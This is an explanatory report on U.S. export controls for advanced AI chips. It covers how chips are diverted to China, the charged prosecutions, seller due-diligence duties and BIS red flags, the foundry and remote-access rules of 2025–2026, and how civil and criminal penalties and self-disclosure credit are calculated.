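# Detecting the diversion of U.S.-controlled AI chips: company compliance, audits, trade records and whistleblowers

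## What the export controls cover and how chips are diverted

The United States restricts exports of its most powerful artificial intelligence (AI) chips, chiefly to keep them from Chinese companies and the Chinese military. Some of the hardware reaches China anyway through diversion, which means sending a controlled chip, or a server containing one, to a destination, user or use other than the one the parties declared or the U.S. government authorized. In several cases that prosecutors have charged, the paperwork named a buyer in the United States or Southeast Asia, and the goods allegedly went on to China or Hong Kong. No single company or agency can track a chip from the factory to its final user, so investigators combine evidence from customs filings, bank records, data center visits and employee tips.

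### Who makes the rules and what they reach

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA) is the legal basis for the present system. Under the Act, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which govern goods with both civilian and military uses. The EAR apply to exports from the United States, re-exports from one foreign country to another, and transfers between parties within one foreign country. BIS also investigates breaches and brings civil cases. The Justice Department brings criminal cases where it has evidence of knowing or willful misconduct, and the two agencies often pursue the same events in parallel (Morrison Foerster, *Managing Export Control Risks in the AI Chip Ecosystem*, 2026).

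Whether a shipment needs a license, meaning BIS's permission for that transaction, depends on what the item is, where it is going, who will use it and for what. Advanced AI chips fall under entry 3A090 of the Commerce Department's control list, and the computers and servers that contain them fall under entry 4A090. BIS sets the threshold for these controls by performance, regardless of brand. Its main measure is total processing performance (TPP), which combines the number of operations a chip can do per second with the number of bits in each operation. *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (The Vanguard USA, 2026) cites a TechCrunch estimate that about 750 Nvidia H100s or H200s have a combined TPP of 12 million, or roughly 16,000 each.

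A license can carry conditions on who may use the hardware and how. When BIS reviews license applications, its stated policy is to presume denial for most advanced chips bound for China and approval for many other countries where a license is required, according to A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026). The strict treatment of China extends to Hong Kong, Macau and the other 21 countries under a U.S. arms embargo, among them Russia, Iran and North Korea.

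The Entity List restricts exports to named foreign organizations, such as the Chinese telecommunications company Huawei, rather than to whole countries. Exporters need a license to supply these organizations, and BIS usually refuses it. The list has traditionally not covered subsidiaries with different names. In September 2025, BIS tried to change this with its Affiliates Rule, which would have covered any company at least half owned by listed organizations. It suspended the rule less than two months later, during trade negotiations with China, according to Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026), and has since extended the suspension. The gap matters less for AI chips when a company's ultimate parent is Chinese, because exporters need a license to sell it those chips anyway. It matters more when the listed company is based elsewhere,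 say in Singapore, and has a sister firm that BIS has not named.

Foundries in Taiwan make most of these chips, but the foreign direct product rule still brings them under U.S. law. The rule covers a product made entirely abroad if it is the direct product of certain U.S. technology or software, or if it comes from a plant that depends on equipment made with such technology or software. For example, two German subsidiaries of the engineering group Robert Bosch used such equipment to make sensors and automotive software, and Bosch sold about $72 million of these goods to Huawei and its affiliates. BIS held that the sales needed U.S. licenses. Bosch itself reported the sales and agreed in June 2026 to pay about $36 million.

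A special version of the rule applies to AI chips worldwide. According to The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), a foreign-made 3A090 chip stays under the EAR after a foreign manufacturer builds it into a board or server. A resale between two Asian companies can therefore break U.S. law even if the server has never been in the United States.

### One chip from designer to user

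A chip usually passes through several hands before anyone computes with it, and each party knows a different part of the story.

| Party | What happens at this step | What it can see | What it usually cannot see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Designer, such as Nvidia | Designs the chip, orders production and sells the result | The number of chips made and its direct customers | Buyers further down, unless its customers name them |
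| Foundry and packager | Make and package the chip, often in Taiwan | The designer's order | Any later sale |
| Server maker | Buys chips and builds them into servers, often in another country | Which chips went into which server, and the first buyer | What that buyer does next |
| Distributor | Buys servers to resell them | Who placed the order and who paid | Whether the customer is the real user |
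| Freight forwarder | Moves the boxes without owning them | Addresses, weights and declared contents | The purpose of the purchase |
| Data center operator | Installs the servers, as owner or as host | The machines and its paying customers | Its customers' own customers |
| Remote user | Rents computing power and owns no hardware | Its own work on the machines | Often, the machines' exact location |

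A distributor in one country can own servers stored in another, and servers can be sold without being moved. The chip designer and the server maker have the best technical records, but they tend to have direct knowledge of only the first or second sale. After that, they depend on what their customers tell them.

BIS's *Part 743* requires foundries to report each quarter on the advanced chips they make for certain designers, giving the designer's name, the product and the quantity. Designers already on BIS's approved list can be exempt. The reports help BIS spot a banned company that orders its own chips through a front company, but they don't cover an ordinary Nvidia server that leaves a distributor two years later.

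The lower half of the table lists the charged cases. In August 2025 the Justice Department charged two Chinese nationals who ran ALX Solutions, a California company, with exporting advanced chips to China through freight forwarders in Singapore and Malaysia. The complaint alleges that shipping papers named forwarders as the final recipients, and that about $1 million came from a company in China that was not a listed buyer. An indictment in November 2025 accused four people of using a Florida company, Janford Realtor, to buy chips and of inventing contracts for customers in Malaysia and Thailand.

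Operation Gatekeeper, which the department announced in December 2025, concerned at least $160 million worth of chips. Prosecutors allege that straw buyers took delivery at U.S. warehouses. One defendant has pleaded guilty, but the allegations against the others are not court findings. The case illustrates a problem for a seller's compliance staff, because a sale to a buyer inside the United States is not an export and the first transaction can therefore look entirely domestic.

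### Licensed sales and rented computing power

Chinese companies can legally use some advanced American chips. President Trump announced on December 8, 2025 that Nvidia could ship its H200 to approved customers in China, and BIS changed its licensing policy to match in January 2026. BIS's *News and Updates* (2026) lists the H200 and AMD's MI325X among the chips that moved to case-by-case review. To qualify, a chip must have a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second, according to Covington's *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026). Nvidia's newer Blackwell flagships exceed these limits.

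The Federal Register (2026) sets out fairly demanding conditions. Shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed half the volume shipped to customers for use in the United States. The buyer must screen remote users, and an independent laboratory must test every shipment before it leaves the country.

An H200 in a Shanghai data center is no longer proof of a violation. An investigator also has to find out whether a license covers that chip, that buyer and that use. Licensed chips can still be diverted, for example if the approved buyer hands the servers to a military institute.

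Renting is harder to classify, because a Chinese company can use a cluster in Malaysia over the internet while the chips stay where the seller declared them to be. For years BIS advised that "the service of providing computational capacity would not be subject to the EAR", because the provider ships nothing to the user. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) quotes that advice and describes how sharply the agency has since departed from it.

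BIS now holds that some rentals of computing power needed an export license all along. Since November 2023, the EAR have required a license to export advanced chips "for" a company headquartered in China, wherever it operates. In November 2026, BIS stated that this wording includes cases where such a company bought the hardware indirectly or remotely used more than half of a data center's computing power. It advised companies in violation to disclose this voluntarily. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) puts "clarification" in quotation marks and calls it expansive, which seems fair, since the earlier cloud advice suggested otherwise. A rental contract can therefore count as evidence of an export violation even though no chip moved.

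### Why shipments to Malaysia and Singapore needed no license

The first controls on AI chips, in October 2022, applied mainly to China and Macau. Within a year, BIS saw Chinese buyers purchasing through third countries. Its October 2023 update extended the license requirement to Vietnam, the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia, among others (Mondaq, *US Government Revises Comprehensive Export Controls On Semiconductors And Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment*, 2023). Exporters then needed licenses to ship to about 40 countries, and to Chinese-headquartered companies anywhere. Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil were not among those countries.

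The five countries nearly came under a license requirement in 2025. The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule, published that January, imposed a worldwide license requirement, with full compliance due on May 15. On May 13 BIS announced that it would rescind the rule, which it never enforced. The text stayed in the regulations for another eighteen months, so lawyers can disagree about whether the five countries had been under a license requirement on paper, though in practice they had not.

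Throughout the periods covered by the ALX allegations (October 2022 to July 2025) and the Janford allegations (September 2023 to November 2025), a seller could ship servers to a Malaysian or Singaporean company without a BIS license, provided that the company had no Chinese parent and the seller did not know the servers were going elsewhere. If the servers were really meant for China, the shipment did need a license, but the papers concealed that destination.

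A license application makes the parties name the end user and lets BIS ask questions before anything ships. Without one, the government had only an ordinary export filing for a permitted destination. Signs of diversion came later, when the servers left Malaysia again, never appeared in the data center that had supposedly ordered them, or turned out to have been paid for by someone in China. In the ALX case, one such sign was that the company failed a BIS end-use check in Singapore, a visit by U.S. officials to confirm that goods are where the exporter said they would be.

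On July 14, 2025, Malaysia began requiring permits for the second leg, the re-export of advanced AI chips from its territory. Under the directive from Malaysia's Ministry of Investment, Trade and Industry (2025), anyone who falsely declares the chips or evades the permit requirement can face enforcement. The permits also cover chips that pass through the country, according to The Decoder's *Malaysia tightens grip on US AI chip shipments*. Before July 14, a re-export from Malaysia could break U.S. law without breaching any Malaysian rule specific to these chips.

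### The rule of November 19, 2026

BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) finally repealed the AI Diffusion Rule and put two narrower controls in its place. (Its text speaks of "super intelligence", or SI, where earlier rules had AI; an executive order changed the term.)

The first control requires a license to send advanced chips and servers to, or transfer them within, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, which BIS considers unusually prone to diversion. BIS reviews applications case by case and weighs how well each country enforces its own export controls. Goods already on their way got 30 days to arrive under the old terms. Recipients with a U.S. headquarters or a U.S. ultimate parent are exempt, so an American cloud company can still equip its Malaysian data center without a license. For exempt shipments, the supplier must report monthly to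 BIS on the parties, final destination, product and quantity. These reports should give BIS a running inventory of exempt hardware in the five countries, something it lacked when the charged shipments took place.

The second control covers data centers worldwide, including American-owned ones. Exporters need a license if they know that chips are going to a data center that gives, or will give, Chinese-headquartered companies access to more than 12 million TPP, equivalent to about 750 H100s. The capacity of linked data centers is added together, so an operator cannot stay under the limit by splitting a cluster between sites. Indirect access also counts, such as when a non-Chinese customer trains models for a Chinese firm. The one notable exception is for commercial recommender systems, such as software that ranks products in an online shop, and using the exception requires a filing with BIS.

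This control also applies after the chips are delivered. If an operator buys servers for a local customer and later rents them to a Chinese company above the threshold, BIS treats the change of use as a transfer that needs its own license. Operators that already had such customers have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to obtain one. Exporters must ask operators about their customers' ownership.

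BIS may lack the authority to regulate rentals at all. WilmerHale points out that the agency had supported the Remote Access Security Act, apparently on the premise that it needed new powers from Congress. The House passed the bill by 369 votes to 22 in January 2026, but it has not become law. A successful court challenge on this ground would presumably leave the five-country requirement in place, since that requirement concerns physical goods.

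The five-country requirement moves part of the checking to before the first delivery, when BIS can examine the named buyer, but it cannot guarantee that the named buyer is the real one. An applicant can submit the same kind of invented contract that prosecutors describe in the Janford indictment, and a genuine buyer can resell its servers a year later. Malaysia's trade minister said in November 2026 that data centers there will have to disclose their chip imports and power use. Comparing the two figures would at least show whether a buyer is running roughly as many chips as it imported.

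## What sellers must find out before they ship

Many of the shipments that led to criminal charges went, on paper, to buyers who could lawfully receive them. Whether the seller is in legal trouble then depends largely on what it knew about the real destination, and U.S. export law defines knowledge broadly.

### What counts as knowing

Under Part 772 of the EAR, people know something if they are aware of it or of a high probability that it is true or will happen. Investigators can infer that awareness from evidence that someone disregarded facts in front of them or deliberately avoided learning more. A sales manager who thinks the chips are almost certainly going to Shenzhen but chooses not to ask has knowledge in the legal sense, while one genuinely deceived by a convincing customer does not.

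BIS does not have to prove knowledge in every civil case, so a company can owe a penalty for an unlicensed export to China even if its staff misread the rules in good faith. But when the paperwork names a permitted buyer in another country, the case against the seller usually depends on what it knew.

Under General Prohibition Ten of the EAR, a person who knows that a violation involving an item has happened or is about to happen may not sell, ship, store, finance or service that item. The rule applies to freight forwarders, banks and repair technicians as well as exporters. For example, a server maker that learns its machines are running in a Chinese data center without the required license cannot legally send spare parts for them.

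A company may have warning signs about a customer before anyone acts on them. Cadence Design Systems sells chip-design software, and one of its customers, Central South CAD Center, was an alias of China's National University of Defense Technology, which is on the Entity List. According to Miller & Chevalier, BIS alleged that Cadence had "reason to know" this because it was aware of circumstances that should have led it to look further. Cadence's legal team eventually made the connection and worked to drop the customer, but exports to an associated organization followed, and BIS treated those as breaches of General Prohibition Ten. In July 2025 Cadence admitted 61 violations and pleaded guilty to a criminal charge.

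Red flags are circumstances that should make a seller look further. BIS's *15 C.F.R. Supplement No. 3 to Part 732*, the agency's standing "Know Your Customer" guidance, gives examples such as an order that does not fit the buyer's needs, or a customer who declines installation included in the price. A seller must ask about any red flag it sees, but otherwise may generally take the customer's word without investigating further. Much of the argument over whether these rules work is about that allowance.

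A seller may not avoid red flags by refusing to look. BIS calls this "self-blinding", and telling salespeople not to discuss where the goods will end up would be a clear example. BIS's *Industry Guidance to Prevent Diversion of Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (May 13, 2025) repeats the ban for AI chips.

BIS can also give companies knowledge by issuing a public warning. On the same day, it warned them that certain Chinese-designed AI chips, such as Huawei's Ascend, had probably been made in violation of the EAR. Morrison Foerster's *AI Diffusion Rule Out but BIS Increases Compliance Obligations for Companies* describes this as conferring "BIS's own knowledge onto industry". After such a warning, a company that deals in those chips can hardly claim it didn't know about the probable violation.

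### The steps of a compliance program

The law does not require most sellers to run a formal compliance program. They run one because it is the practical way to notice red flags and because BIS counts it in their favor when setting a penalty.

A seller must first classify its product. A specialist uses the technical data, chiefly the performance figures, to find the product's entry on the control list, which shows where the product needs a license. Some sellers misclassify products on purpose. Prosecutors allege that the defendants in Operation Gatekeeper described AI chips as "adapters", and that ALX declared its chips as ordinary low-technology goods. Sellers can also make mistakes. Applied Materials, which makes chip-manufacturing equipment, moved some assembly and testing to South Korea after BIS put a customer on the Entity List. Its compliance staff decided that the machines now counted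 as foreign-made, using a test from customs law that does not appear in the EAR. The company agreed in February 2026 to pay about $252 million, the legal maximum.

Staff next screen the names and addresses of everyone in the deal, including the freight forwarder and whoever is paying, against the Consolidated Screening List, which combines the restricted-party lists of several U.S. departments. Then they trace who owns the buyer. By the end they should know whether any listed party is involved and whether the buyer's ultimate parent is based in China or another arms-embargoed country.

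Name matching fails when a listed company trades under a new name, and ownership tracing fails when the registered owner is a front for someone else. *For Compliance Teams* (Kenyon, 2026) relays a CBS News report that some buyers of Nvidia's most advanced chips are American-owned on paper but under Chinese control. A news report does not establish that any sale broke the law, but if this one is right, it exposes a weak point in the November 2026 rule's exemption for recipients with a U.S. parent.

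The seller then asks the buyer for a signed end-user statement. In the version BIS recommends for AI chips, the buyer gives its line of business, the delivery and installation addresses, and the headquarters of its ultimate parent. It also states whether it will use the servers, stock them, rent out their computing power or resell them, and a reseller must name the next customer. The buyer promises to follow the EAR and to require its own customers to do the same.

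A buyer willing to invent whole contracts, as prosecutors say the Janford defendants did, would also sign a false statement. The statement is still useful because it commits the buyer to details that the seller can check against each other for inconsistencies, such as a phone number in the wrong country. Refusal to sign can also be a red flag.

A data center's power capacity is harder to fake than its paperwork. The seller asks the data center to confirm in writing that the end user may operate there and that the site has enough electricity, cooling and floor space for the servers on order. A server with eight Nvidia H200s draws up to about 10 kilowatts, so the seller can multiply that by the number of servers and compare the total with the site's power supply. The check fails if the seller relies on the operator's own figures, or if the building is real and suitable but has no connection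 with the buyer. BIS therefore recommends that suppliers visit the site or send an independent auditor.

A very large data center could also rent a lot of computing power to Chinese AI developers. BIS's guidance calls for extra scrutiny of data centers of 10 megawatts or more, which is enough power to run roughly 8,000 H200s, not counting cooling. But BIS's November 2026 limit on renting to Chinese-headquartered companies is about 750 H200s, which need only about one megawatt. A seller who looks closely only at sites above 10 megawatts would miss many smaller ones that could exceed the new limit.

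If some of the facts don't fit together, the seller has to resolve these red flags, and should do so with evidence such as a lease, a loan agreement or a company register. If doubts remain, it can turn the order down or apply to BIS for a license and disclose everything it has found. This step tends to fail when a salesperson who wants the commission accepts the first plausible explanation, or hears something and doesn't tell the compliance office. Even if the compliance office never hears of it, the company has little protection, because the law can treat an employee's knowledge as the employer's.

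Finally, the seller records what it asked, what it learned, who approved the sale and why. The EAR require companies to keep their transaction records for five years, counted from the export or from any later re-export or diversion they know of. The file protects an honest seller and gives investigators a trail to follow only if it was written at the time of the sale and contains more than ticked boxes. According to Alvarez & Marsal's *AI Technology Export Enforcement* (2026), BIS wants Congress to double the time it has to bring a case from five years to ten. If Congress did so without also extending the record-keeping period, a company could face charges over a sale whose records it had lawfully thrown away.

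Sellers need staff who understand the rules to do this work. BIS found that Bosch's small U.S. export controls team lacked the expertise and resources to handle the 2020 change that brought the company's German-made products under U.S. law.

### The warning signs BIS published in May 2025

BIS's guidance of May 13, 2025 adds eleven red flags for AI chips to the general ones. In plain words, a seller should be wary in the following situations:

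- The customer bought no advanced AI chips before October 2022, when the controls began.
- The customer did buy some before then, but has sharply increased its purchases since.
- The customer gives a home address and no other location, and orders more chips than one person could use.
- The buyer or recipient has little or no presence online, or the English version of its website differs suspiciously from the others.
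- The seller cannot find out where the servers will finally go, or where the customer's ultimate parent has its headquarters.
- The named recipient is in a business that has no use for large numbers of AI chips, such as a mail center or a freight forwarder.
- The customer's address matches or resembles that of a party on a U.S. restricted list.
- The end user's address is a law office, a virtual office or a shipping company.
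- The purchaser is in a country that needs a license for these chips.
- The data center cannot confirm that it has the power, cooling and space to run them.
- A company that rents out computing power cannot confirm that its users are not headquartered in China.

These signs differ a lot in strength. Most neoclouds, companies that buy AI chips to rent them out, have emerged since late 2022, so the first sign on the list describes many honest customers. It is stronger evidence when combined with the date of incorporation, which BIS also recommends checking. Prosecutors note that ALX was formed 20 days after BIS began requiring licenses for the chips in that case. A data center without enough electricity is a much stronger sign, because there are few innocent reasons to send servers to a building that cannot run them.

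The guidance creates no license requirement of its own, and BIS presents much of it as best practice. Its legal weight is indirect, because a seller who ignored a published warning sign will find it harder to claim that the sign meant nothing. Morrison Foerster points out that many of the schemes in the recent cases involved signs from this list, and expects enforcement agencies to assume that intermediaries will recognize them.

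### An invented order

Suppose a U.S. server maker receives an order from a reseller in Portugal, a country where a genuine local customer needs no license. The reseller wants 128 servers with eight H200s each. It registered as a company five months ago and has never bought AI chips. It plans to install the servers at a data center near Porto that has 800 kilowatts of power. The deposit comes from a trading company in the United Arab Emirates that appears nowhere else in the paperwork.

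At about 10 kilowatts each, the servers need roughly 1,280 kilowatts. The site could run at most 80 of them, leaving 48 it could not run. The payment is not on BIS's list of eleven signs, but it resembles the case of the unlisted payer in the ALX complaint. The data center's own customers also matter, because the order's 1,024 H200s have a combined total processing performance of about 16 million, and one large Chinese tenant could take the site over the new limit of 12 million.

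| What the seller notices | It may proceed if | It must ask more if | It must stop if |
|---|---|---|---|
| A five-month-old reseller | Company records show who owns it, and the end user confirms the order directly | It names its owners but not its customer | Its ultimate parent turns out to be in China |
| A site too small for the servers | The operator documents a second site or a finished power upgrade, and a visit confirms it | The operator promises an upgrade but has no contract for it | The operator has never heard of the order |
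| A deposit from the Emirates | The payer is the reseller's documented lender or parent and has no claim on the servers | The reseller calls the payer "a partner" and produces no agreement | The payer is buying for a company in China |
| Unknown tenants at the data center | The operator shares its customer checks, and they show no Chinese-headquartered use above the limit | The checks cover direct customers but not their owners | The operator refuses, and the seller cannot settle the question another way |

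Stopping means not shipping without a license. The seller could still apply for one and give BIS all the facts, though BIS is unlikely to approve a sale to a buyer who has lied about the destination. The seller also has to consider the buyer's answers together. A young company, a planned upgrade and a foreign investor are each common, but if the same person gives all three explanations without any documents, the seller should probably treat the order as a serious red flag.

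A seller has to remember why it refused an order. If a new company with the same address orders the same servers a month later, the seller already has the information it learned about the first company. Cadence's later exports went wrong in a similar way.

### What distributors and cloud providers must do

The duties also apply to companies that resell the hardware outside the United States. A distributor in Singapore that sells ten servers to a firm across town has to classify, screen and ask questions just as the manufacturer did. It often has a better chance than the manufacturer of noticing signs of diversion, because it may meet the buyer in person.

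Under the November 2026 rule, a supplier that wants to show it had no knowledge of a prohibited use must also obtain the data center's checks on its own customers and be able to give them to BIS, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). The checks must cover direct and indirect ownership, so that a Chinese company cannot avoid them by spinning off a subsidiary. If the data center will not or cannot provide enough information, the law presumes that the supplier knows of the prohibited use unless the supplier resolves the doubt before shipping. The older guidance treated a customer's silence as a reason to ask again, but under the new rule a supplier that ships anyway can be in breach.

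A supplier that ships without a license has to notify the recipient of the rule on later changes of use, and the recipient then carries that duty itself. So a cloud provider in Malaysia or Spain has to know who is renting its machines, who owns those customers and whom they are working for. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) advises operators to ban restricted use and resale in their contracts, keep the right to suspend a customer, and count the computing power that each corporate group uses across all linked sites. For operators with several sites, Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) raises the option of separating the machines that serve Chinese customers from the rest.

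Cloud providers had some of these duties before November. The 2025 guidance asked them to attest that they were not giving Chinese-headquartered companies access to advanced chips for training AI models. BIS also warned that it could put a foreign provider on the Entity List for training models that might support Chinese weapons or military intelligence, even if the provider had broken no rule.

### The special rule for chip foundries

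A server maker at least knows that it is selling H200s, but a foundry manufactures chips to another company's design and may not know how powerful the finished product will be. Often the foundry makes only the die, the bare piece of silicon with the circuits on it, and a separate packaging company joins several dies and memory into one chip.

In October 2023 BIS began telling foundries to treat a design with more than 50 billion transistors and high-bandwidth memory as a red flag. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), usually called the foundry due diligence rule, explains why the agency later concluded that this was not enough. Some chips with fewer transistors are powerful enough to need a license. A customer could also order a die just under the limit and have another company build it into something stronger. Contracts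 could forbid the foundry to analyze the design file, and the file might not settle the question anyway.

Since January 31, 2025, BIS has instead required foundries and packaging companies to presume that any logic chip made with a 16- or 14-nanometer or more advanced process is a restricted data center chip that needs a license for every destination. BIS chose criteria that are hard to lie about, because a foundry knows its own manufacturing process and can confirm the number of transistors with the packager.

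As first written, the rule gave a foundry three ways to overcome the presumption:

- The designer is on a list that BIS has approved, which began with 33 companies, among them Nvidia, Apple and Tesla. A designer based in Taiwan or certain allied countries can also count as "authorized" for a time if it agrees to supply information that the foundry passes to BIS.
- The foundry packages the chip itself, outside China and the other restricted countries, and confirms that the finished product has fewer than 30 billion transistors, with somewhat higher limits in later years for chips without high-bandwidth memory.
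- One of the approved packaging companies, 24 at the start, attests to the transistor count instead.

The foundry also completes a vetting form for authorized designers. It covers whether the company is genuine, whether anyone in the deal is on a restricted list, whether a freight forwarder appears as the final destination, and whether anyone seems to be overpaying. An unresolved "yes" counts as a red flag.

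The rule soon ran into a problem of legal drafting. The worldwide license requirement behind the presumption had first appeared in the AI Diffusion Rule, so when BIS abandoned that rule, a foundry could argue that its own duties had lapsed too. The House Select Committee on China (2026) took this up in a letter of August 6, in which its chairman, John Moolenaar, urged BIS to confirm that the foundry rule was still in force. His main example was TSMC, the Taiwanese foundry, which made chips for the design firm Sophgo that, according to the letter, ended up with Huawei. (Sophgo has denied doing business with Huawei.)

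As far as the committee knew, TSMC and other foundries had followed the rule, and lawyers at Miller & Chevalier also considered it still in effect. Moolenaar wanted to deny companies an excuse for ignoring it later. He asked BIS either to publish a clarification or to write a separate worldwide license requirement into the regulations, and requested a briefing by the end of August on whether chips had leaked through the gap.

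BIS adopted his second option in the November 2026 rule. According to The National Law Review, foundries and packagers now need a license, whatever the destination, for an advanced data center chip whose designer is neither approved nor authorized. BIS also closed the two transistor-count routes for designers that have a location or ultimate parent in China, Malaysia, Singapore or several other countries.

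These rules affect many companies not suspected of wrongdoing. The 16- and 14-nanometer processes are about ten years old, and manufacturers use them for phones, televisions and cars. Israeli designers cannot qualify as authorized, according to Holland & Knight, so they need full approval from BIS. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC reportedly pauses shipments to Chinese designers* cites a Nikkei Asia report that TSMC paused several shipments, some of them for designers outside China, while it checked its customers against the new terms.

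### Whether asking is enough

Sellers reasonably object that they can question their own customer, but the customer's customer has no obligation to answer them, and a data center may be unwilling to show a supplier its client list. BIS accepted a version of this argument in the foundry rule, finding that foundries could not reliably verify what their customers told them. It responded with a presumption and a list of designers that the government had vetted. No such list covers most buyers of finished servers, so in countries without a license requirement the seller's own judgment is still the main check before delivery.

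Critics reply that companies often miss diversion because they would rather not see it. David Peters, who runs export enforcement at BIS, told Congress in February 2026 that companies too often treat penalties as a "mere cost of doing business". The House Select Committee on China found that Chinese firms evade foundry checks through shell companies. In March 2026 prosecutors charged the cofounder and then-senior vice president of a U.S. server company with directing the diversion of $2.5 billion worth of servers. The charge has yet to be proven in court, but if it is true, better questionnaires would have made little difference, because someone with power over the sales already knew about the diversion.

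The charged cases give some support to both sides. ALX's suppliers sold to a company in California, and most of the warning signs in that complaint were in ALX's export papers, which the suppliers may never have seen. The Janford case is harder to excuse, because anyone who read the name on an order from Janford Realtor had a reason to ask why a real estate business wanted AI chips.

Careful questions stop buyers with unconvincing stories. They do much less to stop someone with a registered company, a real data center and consistent forged contracts, because the seller is allowed to take a customer's word when nothing looks wrong. The November rule narrows that allowance for data centers, where the supplier now needs information from the operator before it can safely claim ignorance.

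The EAR impose no general duty to report suspicious orders, so a buyer turned away by one seller can try another, and BIS may never learn of the refusal. The version of the Chip Security Act that the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved 42 to 0 in March 2026 would require chipmakers to report credible information about diversion.

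## How penalties are set and why companies report themselves

A company that finds it has made an illegal shipment generally has no duty to tell BIS, and BIS may never find out. To encourage companies to report their own violations, BIS starts the penalty calculation at half the usual level for those that do. Whether reporting is worthwhile depends on how much the company could owe and how likely it is to be caught.

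### Civil and criminal liability

BIS can impose a civil penalty without proving that anyone meant to break the law. The most basic charge requires it to show only that a company exported, re-exported or transferred an item without the license that the EAR required. When BIS revised its penalty guidelines in 2016, it pointed out that this allows civil cases in a much wider variety of circumstances. Some civil charges do require knowledge, including most of the 61 charges against Cadence.

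A criminal conviction requires willfulness, which broadly means that the defendant knew the conduct was unlawful. If a sales director knew that servers were going to Shanghai but honestly believed they needed no license, prosecutors would struggle to convict her, though BIS could still fine her employer.

ECRA sets the maximum civil penalty for each violation at a fixed sum or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. The fixed sum is now $374,474, according to the eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations, so twice the value is greater for any transaction above about $187,000. The fixed sum normally rises with inflation every year, but the White House budget office cancelled the 2026 increase after a government shutdown interrupted the price data, according to Baker McKenzie's *US Inflation Adjustment for Federal Civil Monetary Penalties Nixed for 2026*.

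The maximum criminal penalty is a $1 million fine per violation and, for individuals, 20 years in prison. BIS's *Annual Report to Congress* for fiscal year 2025 lists 65 criminal convictions and prison sentences totaling 2,668 months. Those totals include people who smuggled firearms or drones to Mexico, so little can be learned from them about chip cases. The three defendants in the $2.5 billion case over servers made by Super Micro face up to 20 years in prison if convicted.

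BIS can also deny a company its export privileges. Under a full denial order, the company may not take part in exporting anything subject to the EAR, and nobody else may export such goods to it or service the ones it owns. For a chip designer or server maker that sells mostly abroad, this is probably a greater threat than any fine.

### How BIS calculates a penalty

*Supplement No. 1 to Part 766* contains BIS's guidelines for setting penalties in civil cases that end in a settlement. The guidelines don't bind BIS if a case goes to a judge, and penalties are usually higher once litigation has begun.

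Enforcement staff first decide whether a violation deserves a penalty. If it was an isolated mistake or a good-faith misreading of the rules, BIS frequently closes the matter with a no-action or warning letter. In somewhat more serious cases, it can require training and compliance work under a suspended denial order, without a fine. In fiscal year 2025 the agency sent 455 warning letters and completed 53 civil enforcement actions, with penalties of about $108 million. Cadence's $95 million penalty made up most of that total, and the other 52 actions averaged roughly $245,000.

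BIS then counts the violations, and a single shipment can produce several. For example, an exporter that misclassifies a server might ship it without the required license and make two false statements in the export filing, which would be three violations. In a settlement, BIS generally charges only the most serious violation per transaction. If settlement talks fail, it can charge all three, and the maximum civil penalty applies to each separately.

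Next, the director of BIS's Office of Export Enforcement decides whether the case is "egregious", meaning a particularly serious violation that calls for a strong response. The director looks mainly at whether the company acted willfully or recklessly, how much its managers knew or should have known, and how much the violation harmed the purpose of the controls. Because BIS has a strict licensing policy for China, the harm factor already weighs against chip sellers, so a case could easily become egregious once BIS shows that a manager ignored red flags.

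The last step before calculating the penalty is to determine whether the company disclosed the violation itself. To count as disclosure, its report normally has to reach BIS before the government has learned of the matter from someone else and opened an inquiry. A company that admits the violation after receiving a subpoena can earn credit for cooperation, but usually not for disclosure.

Suppose the server maker in the invented order from Portugal shipped ten servers, worth $3 million in total, and later learned that the reseller's ultimate parent was in China. The shipment needed a license, and the seller had none. The maximum civil penalty is twice the value of the shipment, or $6 million. The table compares the highest base penalty in each of the four cases with the penalty for selling the same buyer a single $30,000 chip, for which the maximum is the fixed sum of $374,474.

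| How BIS classifies the case | Base penalty | Ten servers worth $3 million | One chip worth $30,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not egregious, self-disclosed | Up to half the transaction value | $1.5 million | $15,000 |
| Not egregious, not self-disclosed | Up to the transaction value | $3 million | $30,000 |
| Egregious, self-disclosed | Up to half the civil maximum | $3 million | $187,237 |
| Egregious, not self-disclosed | Up to the civil maximum | $6 million | $374,474 |

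Disclosure halves the penalty ceiling in every case. A finding that the case is egregious doubles the ceiling for the servers. It raises the ceiling for the single chip more than twelvefold, because the fixed sum replaces the chip's small transaction value.

Until September 2024, BIS capped the base penalty in cases that were not egregious, whatever the shipment was worth, so base penalties for expensive goods were much lower than they are now (Thompson Hine, *BIS Enhances Its Enforcement Discretion*). Removing the caps was probably the most important change in the guidelines for sellers of AI servers, because one order can be worth millions.

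BIS then adjusts the base penalty up or down, but never above the civil maximum. It assigns no fixed percentages to the factors it considers, so lawyers can predict quite different penalties from the same facts. Concealment, a pattern of similar violations and earlier warning letters raise the penalty. BIS lowers it if the company stopped the shipments at once, found the cause, disciplined or retrained the people responsible and looked for other violations. BIS also gives credit for exceptional cooperation, such as handing over records held abroad or agreeing to extend the deadline for bringing a case.

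The compliance program can count for or against the company. BIS asks whether the program matched the company's risks at the time and whether it uncovered the problem. Discovering that the Portuguese reseller had a Chinese parent would help the company if the program then stopped the next delivery, but would hurt it if the information was left in a file, particularly if management decided to say nothing.

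BIS also reduces penalties when it would probably have approved a license. Most AI chip sellers can't claim this reduction for shipments to China. Sellers of the H200 may be able to, but only if the buyer and use would have met the licensing conditions.

One of the cooperation factors rewards companies whose past tips to the authorities led to action against someone else. This gives sellers a modest incentive to report suspicious orders they have turned away, because a tip could lower their own penalty if they make a mistake years later.

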